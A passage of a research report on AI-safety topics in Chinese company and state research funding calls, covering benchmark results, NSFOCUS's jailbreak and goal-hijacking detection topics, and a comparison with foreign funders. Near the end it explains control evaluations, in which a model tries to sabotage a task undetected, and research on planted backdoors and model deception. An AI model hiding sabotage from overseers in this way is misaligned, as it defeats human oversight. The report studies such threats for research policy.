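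Political scenarios have a weight of 0.5 in the overall score, personal safety scenarios 0.3 and the rest 0.2. A high score therefore mainly means that a model's answers on political subjects fit Chinese requirements. A model does best on the refusal test by refusing every sensitive prompt, and the benchmark does not measure how often it refuses harmless ones.

For functional safety, testers instead try known attacks from public vulnerability databases, and people check the results. Each weakness gets one score for how much of the system it affects and another, from experts, for how much damage it could do. Higher scores mean greater risk.

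#### Results

The team tested 19 Chinese models. The paper's results table lists 14 open models and 5 closed ones, although its introduction gives 15 and 4. The open models had at most 20 billion parameters, and most of the models tested are much less capable than those of 2026. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | Access | Knowledge | Open questions | Attacks | Refusal | Overall |
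|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | closed | 95.3 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| qwen-plus-0112 (Alibaba) | closed | 92.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | open | 91.9 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 95.9 |
| ERNIE-3.5-128k (Baidu) | closed | 91.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 85.0 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | open | 88.5 | 95.4 | 84.0 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (Alibaba) | open | 89.3 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
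| Baichuan2-13B (Baichuan) | open | 88.4 | 84.6 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Alibaba) | open | 47.2 | 84.9 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 69.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models are safer. Overall scores in the Qwen2.5 family do rise with model size, but much of the gain is in knowledge. From the smallest model to the 14-billion-parameter one, the knowledge score rises by about 45 points, while the score on open questions rises by about 14. The smallest Qwen2.5 model also refuses sensitive prompts more often than Baidu's ERNIE.

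They also conclude that closed models are generally safer than open ones. All five closed models score above 94, but the size limit applied only to the open models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being closed from the effect of size. The open Qwen2.5-14B does better overall than three of the five closed models.

Their third conclusion, that a newer model version improves safety more than a larger size does, is weakly supported. In the text, they report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did better against attacks in version 2.5 than in version 2, but in the results table its score falls from 86.7 to 84.0. They also report a gain of 8.2 points on the education scenarios, while the gain in the table is 0.2.

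Eighteen of the 19 models did better on education than on the general scenarios. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of the benchmark are too easy to distinguish the models well, and the strongest models score above 97 on education.

The published risk scores in the functional tests range from 2 to 4.8 out of 10. Two Qwen2 models of very different sizes received the highest score, for data security. Most of the problems, such as sending data without encryption, were in the operating system or the software that served the models. A university that installs an open model on its own server would have to fix these problems itself, whichever model it chose.

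### Other projects

M3-SafetyBench is the only confirmed safety project from either fund. The CCF fund's 150 or more projects very likely include others, given its topics since 2020.

The 2020 and 2021 rules require the acknowledgement "Sponsored by CCF-Ant Research Fund". Some papers may use "CCF-AFSG" instead. This could be an older name for the same fund, since AFSG matches the initials of Ant Financial Services Group, the company's former English name, but neither set of rules mentions it.

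As with Alibaba, an acknowledgement of Ant in a paper may refer to a joint laboratory instead of an open fund. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists a joint research centre with Ant on "AI and security" among the projects of staff member Liu Gongshen. The project runs from December 2023 to December 2026, three times as long as an open-fund grant.

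## The Zhipu large-model fund and the NSFOCUS Kunpeng fund

In October 2022, the large language model developer Zhipu and the network security company NSFOCUS opened separate calls with CCF two days apart. Zhipu's topics covered the models themselves, including some weaknesses that matter for safety. NSFOCUS had no topic on the safety of AI models that year, but it had one in 2023 and two in 2024.

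The table compares Zhipu's only known call with the latest known call from NSFOCUS.

| | Zhipu, 2022 | NSFOCUS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 15 | 23 |
| Grant (yuan) | 100,000–200,000 | normally at least 80,000 |
| Donated computing | yes, depending on the project | none mentioned |
| Time to apply | 11 weeks | about a month |
| Applicant's qualifications | doctorate in AI or data science | doctorate and senior professional title |
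| Required results | none specified | usually a paper, a patent application, a report and a prototype with source code |
| Ownership | shared by the author, the university and Zhipu | shared in the same way, with free priority use for NSFOCUS |

### Zhipu's terms and the donated computing

Zhipu and CCF wanted to give every researcher a chance to work on large models, according to CCF's rules for the fund, but applicants needed a good grounding in pre-trained models. These models learn general patterns from a large body of data before being adapted to a particular task. A robustness specialist who had only worked on older image classifiers might not have qualified.

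A third company, Paratera, which rents out supercomputing time, provided the computing. The amount depended on each project's needs, and the rules guaranteed no minimum. Like Tencent's offer of cloud computing, this could have been worth more than the cash, especially to a team that wanted to retrain a model to resist attacks or record what happens inside it as it answers.

Winners could also choose which model to study, as the rules did not require them to use Zhipu's models or software. Baidu, by contrast, expected its winners to work with PaddlePaddle. Zhipu's winners could spend the money on any research cost outside a short list of exclusions, such as investments, fines and staff members' degree courses.

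The reviewers had until the end of March 2023 to finish their reviews. Winners then had about nine months for the research, with results due by the end of December and a final defence in March 2024. The rules don't mention a confidentiality agreement, although a winner's contract could have included one.

### Robustness, overconfidence and facts

Three of the 15 topics CCF lists for the Zhipu fund are about safety in the broad sense. Robustness counts as model safety, and overconfidence and factuality count as reliability.

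A model is robust if its answer stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, a language-model filter that catches an insult may miss it after the writer replaces one letter with a similar-looking symbol. Zhipu regarded such failures as a potential security threat in real use. It combined robustness in one topic with generalisation, which here means how well a pre-trained model performs on the tasks people later adapt it to. An applicant could have worked only on generalisation, so the topic guaranteed less safety research than its title suggests.

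The overconfidence topic concerns data unlike anything in a model's training. When given such data, a model is often as confident in a wrong answer as it is in a correct answer about familiar data. Zhipu suggested Bayesian methods as a remedy.

An ordinary neural network has one fixed setting of its parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. A Bayesian network considers many settings that are plausible given the training data, and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable settings. Suppose a model sorts messages to a hospital into urgent and not urgent, and four settings are equally probable:

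| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Setting D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a familiar kind of message is urgent | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Chance that an unfamiliar kind of message is urgent | 99% | 10% | 95% | 20% | 56% |

An ordinary network that had ended up with setting A would have given an answer about the unfamiliar message with 99 per cent confidence. The average of 56 per cent shows that the training data doesn't settle the question, so the hospital could pass the message to a nurse.

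The method is difficult to apply to large models because nobody can average over every plausible setting of billions of parameters. Researchers use approximations, such as training several copies of a model and comparing their answers. Training five copies takes about five times as much computing as training one, so the donated computing would have been useful. Copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case the average would still be overconfident.

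On factuality, Zhipu wanted models to do better at tasks that depend on factual knowledge, and left the method open. This overlaps with overconfidence, but a project could improve one without the other. Correcting a model's knowledge will help if it has learned the wrong date for a treaty, but a model that invents a date it has never seen also needs a way to detect that it lacks the information.

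Two other topics were closely related to reliability. One was testing in detail which facts and concepts large models have learned, to help users choose between models. The other was developing dialogue models whose replies fit common sense and known facts, though Zhipu also wanted the replies to be relevant and varied.

The call opened on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This may be why the list contains nothing on jailbreaks, harmful answers or alignment with human values. But applications stayed open until 31 December, so academics had a month to try ChatGPT before applying, and Zhipu let them go beyond the suggested research under each topic. A proposal on jailbreaks could have fitted under robustness, since many jailbreaks work by rewording a question.

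### How NSFOCUS chooses and supervises projects

NSFOCUS intended its Kunpeng fund for "small and micro" projects at universities and institutes in China. In 2022 it set aside at least 1 million yuan, according to CCF's rules for that year. The normal minimum grant was 80,000 yuan, so 1 million yuan would have paid for at most twelve grants of that size, although that year's list had 21 topics. Later calls kept the same normal minimum but gave no total.

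In 2024, the fund began requiring applicants to have both a doctorate and a senior professional title, when previously either had been enough. This excluded many young academics, for whom a grant of 80,000 yuan would have mattered most.

Reviewers considered six things, which CCF described in the same terms in 2024 as in the two earlier calls:

- the significance of the research, including its market prospects
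- the technology the applicant already had, including its maturity, the applicant's intellectual property, and any comparisons with leading technology or tests with products
- the research plan, its technical targets and its originality
- the schedule and budget
- the form and number of the results
- the ability of the applicant and the team

CCF and NSFOCUS then made the final choice and set the size of each grant, considering the reviewers' opinions and the company's circumstances. In 2023 and 2024, the timetable also included a defence between the application deadline and the announcement of the results.

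These criteria favour work already close to use. A team with a working detector for malicious prompts could show maturity, a market and perhaps a patent. A team studying why safety training fails on some prompts might have an original plan but little to offer on the other criteria.

#### Research for the company's products

NSFOCUS said that the fund should support innovation in its products. Much of the wording about combining outside research with the value of a company's products also appears in CCF's 2023 call with Phytium, so it may be standard text. But some NSFOCUS topics name specific products. One project in CCF's 2022 topic list had to run simulated attacks on the company's cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. A 2024 project on protecting data had to deliver a prototype that runs on Fengyunwei, NSFOCUS's large model for security.

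#### Confidentiality and publication

Applicants to the NSFOCUS fund, like those to Phytium's, had to be able to sign a confidentiality agreement and related commitments. The calls don't define what is confidential, how long the duty lasts or whether NSFOCUS may check a paper before publication. Those points would be in the contract, which CCF, NSFOCUS, the project leader and the university had three months to sign.

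NSFOCUS could send experts to inspect a project while it was running. CCF paid the money in stages on the company's behalf. When the project ended, the winner had to give NSFOCUS the final report and all the technical results required by the contract.

The duty can't cover everything, because 22 of the 23 topics in 2024 required at least one paper at a venue ranked B or above by CCF. The papers had to be "joint", which probably means with NSFOCUS staff as co-authors. A team might, for example, publish how its detector works but keep its collection of successful attacks private. That would protect users of vulnerable models but make the detector harder for other researchers to check.

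### What NSFOCUS means by AI security

Nearly all of NSFOCUS's topics are about security in some form, so the share of security topics is less informative here than it is for Tencent or Alibaba. It is more useful to separate topics about making AI safer from those about using AI to protect something else.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| Topics under an AI heading | 0 | 4 | 8 |
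| Topics mainly about the safety of AI models | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Topics on detecting deepfakes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some topics on the 2022 list already used AI as a tool, for example to detect unknown attacks. One topic concerned "multi-agent systems" under attack, meaning networks of controllers that coordinate with one another rather than the language-model agents of later calls.

#### One broad topic in 2023

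CCF's 2023 call had a four-part topic on the security of AI itself. One part covered attacks on models during training and use, and ways to make models more robust. Another covered how attackers extract private data from a model or copy the model. The other two were interpretability, including explanations of how attacks and defences work, and measuring and correcting unfair bias.

NSFOCUS asked for a robustness prototype, a privacy prototype, an interpretability technique and a method for measuring or correcting bias, all with source code, plus a paper, a patent application and a technical report. The project was to last one year, and the grant was normally at least 80,000 yuan. Each of the four areas could take a whole doctorate, so a small team could realistically have adapted existing methods in all four or done original work in one. The contract may have required fewer outputs.

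The deepfake topic covered images and video. For video, NSFOCUS suggested examining single frames and changes over time, since a face may look real in every frame but move unnaturally. Winners had to build a prototype for each medium, but NSFOCUS set no minimum accuracy.

#### Two of eight topics in 2024

Six of the eight topics under "AI security" in the 2024 call are about using AI to protect networks and software. They cover detecting phishing websites, interpreting security logs, finding and repairing flaws in code, improving a network's defences, detecting unknown attacks and analysing traffic.

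Some of this work would create new risks. In the topic on network defence, a large model finds weak points, writes new rules and adjusts the network by itself. NSFOCUS wanted the new rules to be at least 90 per cent effective in a simulated network, but did not include a task on human approval or on undoing bad changes. Another topic included an AI agent that imitates the long, hidden attacks of well-resourced hackers so that security teams can practise against them, but no task on preventing misuse of the agent.

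The two topics about the safety of AI itself cover recommendation systems and large models. An attacker can poison a recommendation system by feeding it false data. For example, a seller might create hundreds of accounts that "like" a popular phone and the seller's phone case, so that the system learns to recommend the case to people who buy the phone. NSFOCUS was also concerned about rumours and public order. Researchers were to design poisoning attacks that existing defences miss, then find the fake users and remove their data.

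A topic on self-driving cars, listed outside the AI heading, included simulated attacks on sensors and decision algorithms. The winner had to simulate at least five such weaknesses, and at least five more in software and networks. The topic is partly about model safety, but it is not in the table because much of the work is ordinary computer security.

### Testing and guarding large models

The 2024 topic on assessing the risks of large models is the most detailed large-model safety topic in either fund. It has four goals, each with its own paper and patent requirement. The call doesn't make clear whether one team had to meet all four.

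#### Automatic test questions

Experts usually write the prompts that test whether a model gives harmful answers, but this is slow and leaves gaps in what is tested. NSFOCUS wanted researchers to write a small set of examples and have a language model produce many more, a technique known as self-instruct. At least 90 per cent of the generated prompts had to be usable.

The prompts had to cover six general risks: sensitive political and military questions, harm to national sovereignty and image, terrorism and violence, sexual content, controlled goods such as guns and drugs, and incitement or other improper speech. They also had to cover business risks in finance, medicine, telecoms and sales. One example was an AI agent making an unauthorized financial transaction, so this part of the topic overlaps with agent security.

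#### Detecting attacks in prompts

The second goal was a classifier that separates normal prompts from jailbreaks and "goal hijacking", in which an attacker's text replaces the task a model was supposed to do. The team had to collect at least 30,000 examples in total and cover at least five languages. The classifier had to be 90 per cent accurate and check each prompt within a second. NSFOCUS also wanted a way to update it as new attacks appeared, which matters because attackers can keep rewriting a prompt until it gets through.

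#### Filtering conversations

A separate model was to detect harmful content in conversations with a large model, including risks that become clear only over several messages. It had to find at least 90 per cent of harmful cases and raise false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of test cases.

A filter could meet these targets even if most of the conversations it flagged were harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A filter that just met the targets would catch 900 of them, but could also flag almost 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged conversations would then be harmful. A company could use such a filter to choose conversations for a closer check, but blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many ordinary users.

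#### Models that handle images

The last goal was to evaluate models that work with several kinds of input, such as text and images. These models have weaknesses that text-only models don't. For example, a harmless question can become dangerous when combined with a picture. The winner had to build a framework with at least 1,500 test items and try it on at least three models.

This part also included studying how defences and alignment methods affect the safety of such models, and whether methods for making models more trustworthy still work when images are involved. This work is the closest NSFOCUS came to alignment research. The other three goals would produce tools that a security company could sell to businesses with their own chatbots.

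### Later rounds and funded projects

A brief search found no Zhipu call after 2022. More searches for NSFOCUS found no call for 2025 or 2026, so if the fund continued, it is unknown what "AI security" covered in those years. The 2024 projects were due for their final defence in November 2025.

It is also unclear which safety projects either fund paid for. No award list for the Kunpeng fund has turned up, and nobody can infer the winners from the topics. The best remaining lead is the acknowledgements in papers. Zhipu's winners had to include the phrase "Sponsored by CCF-Zhipu.AI Large Model Fund", which is easy to search for. NSFOCUS prescribed only a Chinese sentence, so the fund's name may vary in English papers, and a search should include both "NSFOCUS" and "Kunpeng". Searching for "Kunpeng" alone would return many false matches because Huawei's processors have the same name.

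## Which safety questions the calls ask and which they leave out

Across all the funds, companies mostly wanted research on protecting payments, accounts and networks. Since large models came into wide use, they have also shown more interest in research on false and harmful output. They rarely wanted research on whether an AI system does what people intend, and no known topic covers whether a model might deceive the people who supervise it.

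### Topic counts by fund and year

The table combines the counts for the individual funds. "No list" means no topic list has turned up for that year, and "unsorted" means too little is known about the topics to classify them. Baidu's figures are for research directions, which are smaller than topics, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

| Fund | Year | Topics | Model safety | Reliability | Content safety | Agent security | Platform security |
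|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2020 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tencent | 2021 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tencent | 2022 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Tencent | 2023 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tencent | 2024 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tencent | 2025 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tencent | 2026 | 43, unsorted | – | – | – | – | – |
| Baidu | 2020–2021 | unsorted | – | – | – | – | – |
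| Baidu (directions) | 2022 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu (directions) | 2023 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu (directions) | 2024 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu | 2025–2026 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 2021 (apparently) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2022, second batch | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2023 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba (Yaochi) | 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
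| Alibaba (Alimama) | 2024 | 10, unsorted | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 2025–2026 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ant (CCF) | 2020 | 29, partly sorted | at least 2 | – | – | – | at least 1 |
| Ant (CCF) | 2021 | 51, partly sorted | at least 1 | – | – | – | at least 1 |
| Ant | 2022–2024 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ant (CCF) | 2025, first batch | 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ant (CAAI) | 2026 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
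| Zhipu | 2022 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 2023–2026 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |
| NSFOCUS | 2022 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | most |
| NSFOCUS | 2023 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | most |
| NSFOCUS | 2024 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | most |
| NSFOCUS | 2025–2026 | no list | – | – | – | – | – |

A company may have kept funding research even if a list is missing. In October 2024, for example, Ant and CCF announced the third phase of their green computing and privacy computing funds, according to a notice on besthub.dev. The two funds were worth tens of millions of yuan, but neither theme is AI safety.

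Without Baidu and the partly sorted lists, the table covers 312 topics. Nine of them, or 3 per cent, are about model safety. Three deal with face recognition, and three with language models or agents: Zhipu's robustness topic, NSFOCUS's 2024 topic on assessing large models, and Ant's 2026 topic on controllable agents. The other three are about energy controllers, recommendation systems and the security of AI in general. Nearly everything NSFOCUS funds is about security. Excluding it as well leaves 258 topics, of which 39 are about safety in the broad sense, including 22 on platform security.

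Reliability topics show the clearest growth. All six date from October 2022 or later, and four from 2025 or 2026. Agent security first appeared in 2025. The only clear decline is at Baidu, which dropped robustness and interpretability in 2023. Tencent's platform security topics went from four to three, a change too small to mean much.

### Safety as a suggestion within other topics

A count of topics misses safety work that a company suggested as part of something else. Tencent's 2025 list is detailed enough to check this. Apart from the seven safety topics and the four on databases, it has 28 topics with 100 suggested lines of research between them. Five of the 100 have a recognisable safety aim:

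- aligning agents' decision models with human preferences
- reducing hallucination in medical models
- reducing hallucination in systems that look up text, images and video before answering
- checking that a palm held over a payment scanner belongs to a living person
- extracting and displaying the reasoning of a model that designs image layouts

Tencent mentioned human preferences in one other topic, on image understanding, where it wanted to use preference learning to help a model understand game artwork and 3D characters. Alignment in the sense of making a system follow people's wishes therefore appears only once on the list.

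The 2023 list had less on hallucination. In its topic on learning from few examples, Tencent suggested using intermediate reasoning steps to improve answers and removing steps that contain hallucinations. A medical topic included using a database of medical facts to make a model's output more accurate. Two years later, the list had a separate topic on hallucination as well as the two suggestions above.

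### Five subjects checked by name

The table's classes are broad, so a fund could list a model-safety topic and still leave out the questions that concern many AI safety researchers. Five of these questions are absent or nearly absent from the lists.

**Alignment of advanced models.** Baidu's brief mention of "SuperAlignment" in 2024 is the only reference in the calls to systems more capable than their supervisors. NSFOCUS wanted a study of how alignment methods affect models that handle images, but only as part of a larger topic.

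**Interpretability.** Ant had a full topic on interpretable machine learning for financial decisions in 2020. Since then, interpretability has appeared mainly as part of other work. No known topic involves examining the inside of a language model to find out what goal it is pursuing.

In 2025, Tencent used the word "deception" to describe agents that fake their identity to other agents. It didn't ask whether a model might mislead its own developers.

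**Dangerous capabilities.** NSFOCUS's test prompts about guns and drugs show whether a model refuses, not what it could do if it complied. Tencent's topic on bots came a little closer to measuring capability, because researchers would study how well large models imitate human behaviour. Neither company asked for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Ant's 2026 topic on controllable agents may include **human oversight**, but only the title is known. Baidu asked for better model critics in 2024, but for automatic evaluation rather than human oversight.

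Some of these gaps may come from how companies divide their funding. Tencent, for example, put automated red-teaming in its separate doctoral programme, and other companies may do such work themselves. The missing lists could also contain exceptions.

### What Chinese state programmes ask

The state science foundation's programme on explainable and general AI is about why models work. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists "grokking" as a research topic, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. It also lists sudden jumps in error during training, abilities that emerge as models grow, and the mechanisms behind step-by-step reasoning. Baidu's 2022 direction on deep learning theory was similar, and its 2024 list still included how optimisation algorithms converge, which NSFC's programme also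 covers.

The NSFC programme is not an AI safety programme either. Some of its work on explainable AI is for studying chemical reactions and diagnosing rare diseases, where the scientist wants to understand the molecule or the patient. Its guide has no topic on jailbreaks, deception or human oversight. It also has none on fraud, content moderation or the identity of agents, which the companies do fund.

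The 2026 round moved further towards applications. NSFC kept a project on how large networks learn, with tests on models of at least a billion parameters. But most of the other topics concern science, medicine or engineering, such as fusion reactors and aircraft engines. The topic most relevant to safety is world models for robots and other agents. Researchers are to measure the model's uncertainty, plan within limits on risk and develop ways to make safe decisions. The model must not break physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy, in more than 5 per cent of cases. Tencent's 2023 topic on energy controllers was similar, but the state project is much larger.

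| NSFC programme | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small exploratory projects | about 15, at 400,000 yuan | none |
| Key projects | about 6, at 3 million yuan | about 5, at 2 million yuan |
| Integration projects | about 3, at 8–12 million yuan | about 4, at 3–5 million yuan |
| Planned total | 48–60 million yuan | 22–30 million yuan |

The small projects of 2025 each provided about 133,000 yuan a year, close to the size of a company grant. Without them, a small group with an idea about why models fail has one fewer place to apply, although it could still apply for an ordinary NSFC grant.

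The national major project on AI overlaps directly with the companies' interest in hallucination. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), the guide to the project's first open call of 2026, lists six tasks. Five are about scientific agents, data and computing. The sixth is a toolkit to detect and repair hallucinations in scientific work, including invented citations, experiments that nobody could carry out, and explanations that seem consistent but contradict known science. This task also covers attacks through outside tools and errors that grow as several agents work together.

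The targets are stricter than those in most company calls. The toolkit must detect at least 90 per cent of false citations and lower the average hallucination rate by at least 15 per cent without reducing general ability. Three teams are to compete on the task. "Alignment" in the title means agreement with scientific mechanisms, not with human intentions.

This call also requires projects to bring in at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of state money. Those sources could include companies, so research on a question set by the state may still depend on a partner willing to fund most of the work.

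Other state programmes fund some of the same topics as the companies. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology planned 19 tasks on governing cyberspace, with 228 million yuan of state money. The tasks were divided into four fields, one of which included content governance. Shanghai's science commission included large models with traceable and explainable knowledge as a research direction in 2025, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*. Content safety and interpretability therefore both have state funders, but deception and human oversight appear in none of these state calls.

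### What foreign safety funders ask

The contrast is much greater with funders whose purpose is AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a US funder that has since changed its name, described 21 research areas for grants in its *TAIS RFP* (2025). In the area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, it wanted examples of models competently pursuing goals that their developers had tried to forbid. It excluded from this area cases in which a model "merely" hallucinates or makes a mistake, because it expected such errors to decline as models became more capable.

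Chinese companies have the opposite priority. A false statement in a medical answer or an investment report can harm a customer now, so they want a remedy even if a better model would solve the problem in two years. Open Philanthropy also cared more about misbehaviour that nobody had tried to cause than about attacks by users, whereas most of the companies' model-safety topics involve an attacker.

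Three more of its areas are close to company topics in technique but have a different aim:

- **Backdoors.** Tencent wanted to protect face recognition from hidden triggers in 2020. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to plant backdoors in language models on purpose, then see whether safety training removes them. A backdoored model stands in for one that has become misaligned by itself.
- **Worst-case behaviour.** NSFOCUS wanted filters around a large model. Open Philanthropy's area on alternatives to adversarial training covered only changes to the model itself, since attackers or the model might find ways around a filter.
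- **Unlearning.** Tencent suggested editing a model's parameters in 2025 to replace wrong facts. Open Philanthropy wanted to remove dangerous knowledge, such as parts of virology, so thoroughly that an adversary with full access to the parameters couldn't recover it.

The company lists include nothing like control evaluations. In this kind of test, a "red team" controls an AI model and tries to sabotage a task without getting caught. A "blue team" designs the surrounding system, which may include human reviewers or other models, and tries to get useful work done safely. If the task is writing software, for example, the red team might have the model hide a security hole in the code, and the blue team succeeds if its checks catch the hole before anyone uses the program. The test assumes that the model may be working against its developers, and none of the known company topics starts from that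 assumption.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that began in July 2025. The institute's definition of alignment includes keeping AI under human oversight and control. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One project, led by the non-profit LawZero, is to build a system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them in ordinary language, so that people can inspect the reasoning. The developers will train the checking part to act as little as possible on its own, which should reduce the risk of deception. Another project applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI.

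Company money can support research on oversight and deception. The programme's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its partners also include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. But UK AISI runs the programme, and outside experts and a moderation board assess the full proposals, whereas in the Chinese funds the company writes the questions.

### Why the lists look like this

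#### Product needs

The companies' products explain most of the topics in the calls. Ant asked about face payment, Alibaba about pirated video and NSFOCUS about tools a security firm could sell. Tencent's topics on liveness checks changed with its product, although the security problem stayed much the same. In 2020 they were about faces. In 2023, the year it launched palm payment, Tencent asked for palm liveness checks that would work on different devices. By 2025 it listed fake-hand attacks among the product's problems and suggested detecting them by skin material, veins and heartbeat.

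The companies' products are a weaker explanation for the gaps. Tencent's public AI assistant, Yuanbao, appears in the 2025 list as an example of AI search. An assistant that millions of people can use needs to resist jailbreaks, but the list has no topic on them. Tencent may prefer to study jailbreaks itself, since the results would show attackers where its model is weak.

Tencent also funds basic research that has no immediate product. The same 2025 list includes a topic on the theory of quantum computing, including the limits of quantum algorithms, even though Tencent says there that the hardware still faces major obstacles. If Tencent can wait years to use quantum theory, the lack of an immediate product can't be the whole reason it leaves out alignment theory.

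#### Regulation

Three sets of Chinese rules could have shaped the later calls.

The interim measures on generative AI, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023, apply to services for the public in China. Providers must prevent unlawful output, take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable, and correct the model when they find unlawful content. A service that can influence public opinion needs a security assessment. Research on models that aren't available to the public is exempt.

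In February 2024, the security standard TC260-003 turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, from banned political content to discrimination and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable.

The labelling rules of March 2025 cover generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and mark material they suspect is generated.

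| Date | Rules | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | | Zhipu, NSFOCUS |
| April 2023 | Draft of the interim measures | Huawei |
| 15 May 2023 | | Tencent |
| July 2023 | Final interim measures | |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim measures take effect | |
| February 2024 | Security standard | |
| July 2024 | | Baidu |
| 21 August 2024 | | NSFOCUS |
| March 2025 | Labelling rules | |
| Summer 2025 | | Ant, first batch |
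| 1 September 2025 | Labelling rules take effect | |

Tencent published its 2023 call two months before the final measures came out, so those measures can't explain the call's topics. The draft measures had been public for five weeks, but Tencent's teams may have written their questions before the draft appeared. In any case, the call had no topic on content safety, and its only model-safety topic was about controlling energy equipment.

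The best evidence for a legal influence is NSFOCUS's topic on assessing large models. CCF (2024) published the call six months after the security standard. Companies that had to test their models would need many prompts about banned content, and NSFOCUS wanted a method for producing them automatically. NSFOCUS had also renamed its AI heading from "AI empowerment and confrontation" in 2023 to "AI security". The company could profit from the new duties even if few of them applied to its own products.

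Tencent's 2025 topic on generated content also fits the labelling rules. A platform that has to mark suspected AI material needs a way to detect it in files without a hidden label, and one of Tencent's suggestions was to make generated output more compliant. But Tencent's stated reason for the topic was the rapid growth of generated content, and both Tencent and Alibaba had topics on altered video in 2022, before any of these rules.

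Baidu is the clearest counterexample. It offered a public chatbot and had the same duties as other providers, but its July 2024 list contained nothing on harmful output or hallucination. The law may create a need without leading the company to ask academics for help. It also gives companies little reason to ask about the subjects the calls leave out, because none of the three sets of rules includes a test for whether a model deceives its supervisors or evades their control.

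#### The state of the field

Companies can only ask about problems they know of. This may explain why Zhipu's 2022 list, which predates ChatGPT, has nothing on jailbreaks, and why agent identity became a topic only in 2025.

It explains Tencent's 2023 list less well. In April of that year, CCF published guidance for a Huawei fund on the security of system software, with a page on the new risks of large models. Huawei listed harmful and biased training data, vulnerability to adversarial attacks, poor interpretability, poisoning during training, leaks of fine-tuning data, and model theft. This background to Huawei's topics shows that a large Chinese company could describe these problems five weeks before Tencent published its list, though it doesn't show that Huawei paid for work on every risk. Of the 14 topics that Tencent placed under large models, only the one on energy control was mainly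 about safety.

Lack of knowledge is an even weaker explanation for why the 2025 calls leave out deception. By then, Open Philanthropy could already cite several experiments in which models appeared to deceive their supervisors without being told to. It suggested follow-up projects that a university group could attempt, such as changing parts of the prompt to find out what triggers the behaviour. Tencent and Ant could therefore have included the subject when they wrote their lists that year.

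## How company-written calls affect what academics choose to study

Funded projects can match the company's topic list because the winners were already working on those topics (selection) or because the call led them to switch to those topics (redirection). In both cases, the winners publish papers that resemble the call, so a reader can't tell selection from redirection using only papers published after the award.

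If the funds only support work academics already do, adding a safety topic such as deceptive models to a company's list would send money to academics who already study deception. If the funds change what academics study, the company could bring new people into the subject by listing it, and could also draw them away from subjects it leaves out.

The best studies of targeted funding, meaning grants on topics chosen by the funder, come from the United States and Europe. They mostly find that the grants go largely to academics who already work on or near the topic, and that any change in what academics study is small or temporary. No known study of this kind covers the Chinese company funds.

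### How to tell selection from redirection

A good test would follow three groups for several years before and after a call: winners, applicants who narrowly missed a grant, and similar academics who didn't apply. The invented figures below show what each explanation would predict if 40 per cent of each group's papers were on the topic before the call.

| Explanation | Winners | Narrowly rejected | Similar non-applicants |
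|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% |
| The grant redirects people | 40% → 60% | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% |
| Applying redirects people | 40% → 60% | 40% → 60% | 40% → 40% |
| The whole field moves | 40% → 60% | 40% → 60% | 40% → 60% |

The winners' papers alone would not show which of the last three rows applies. The last row is a serious possibility for research on large models, because many computer scientists turned to them after the release of ChatGPT, with or without a company grant. Rejected applicants matter just as much as winners, because writing a proposal takes weeks of reading and planning, and an academic may pursue the idea with other money.

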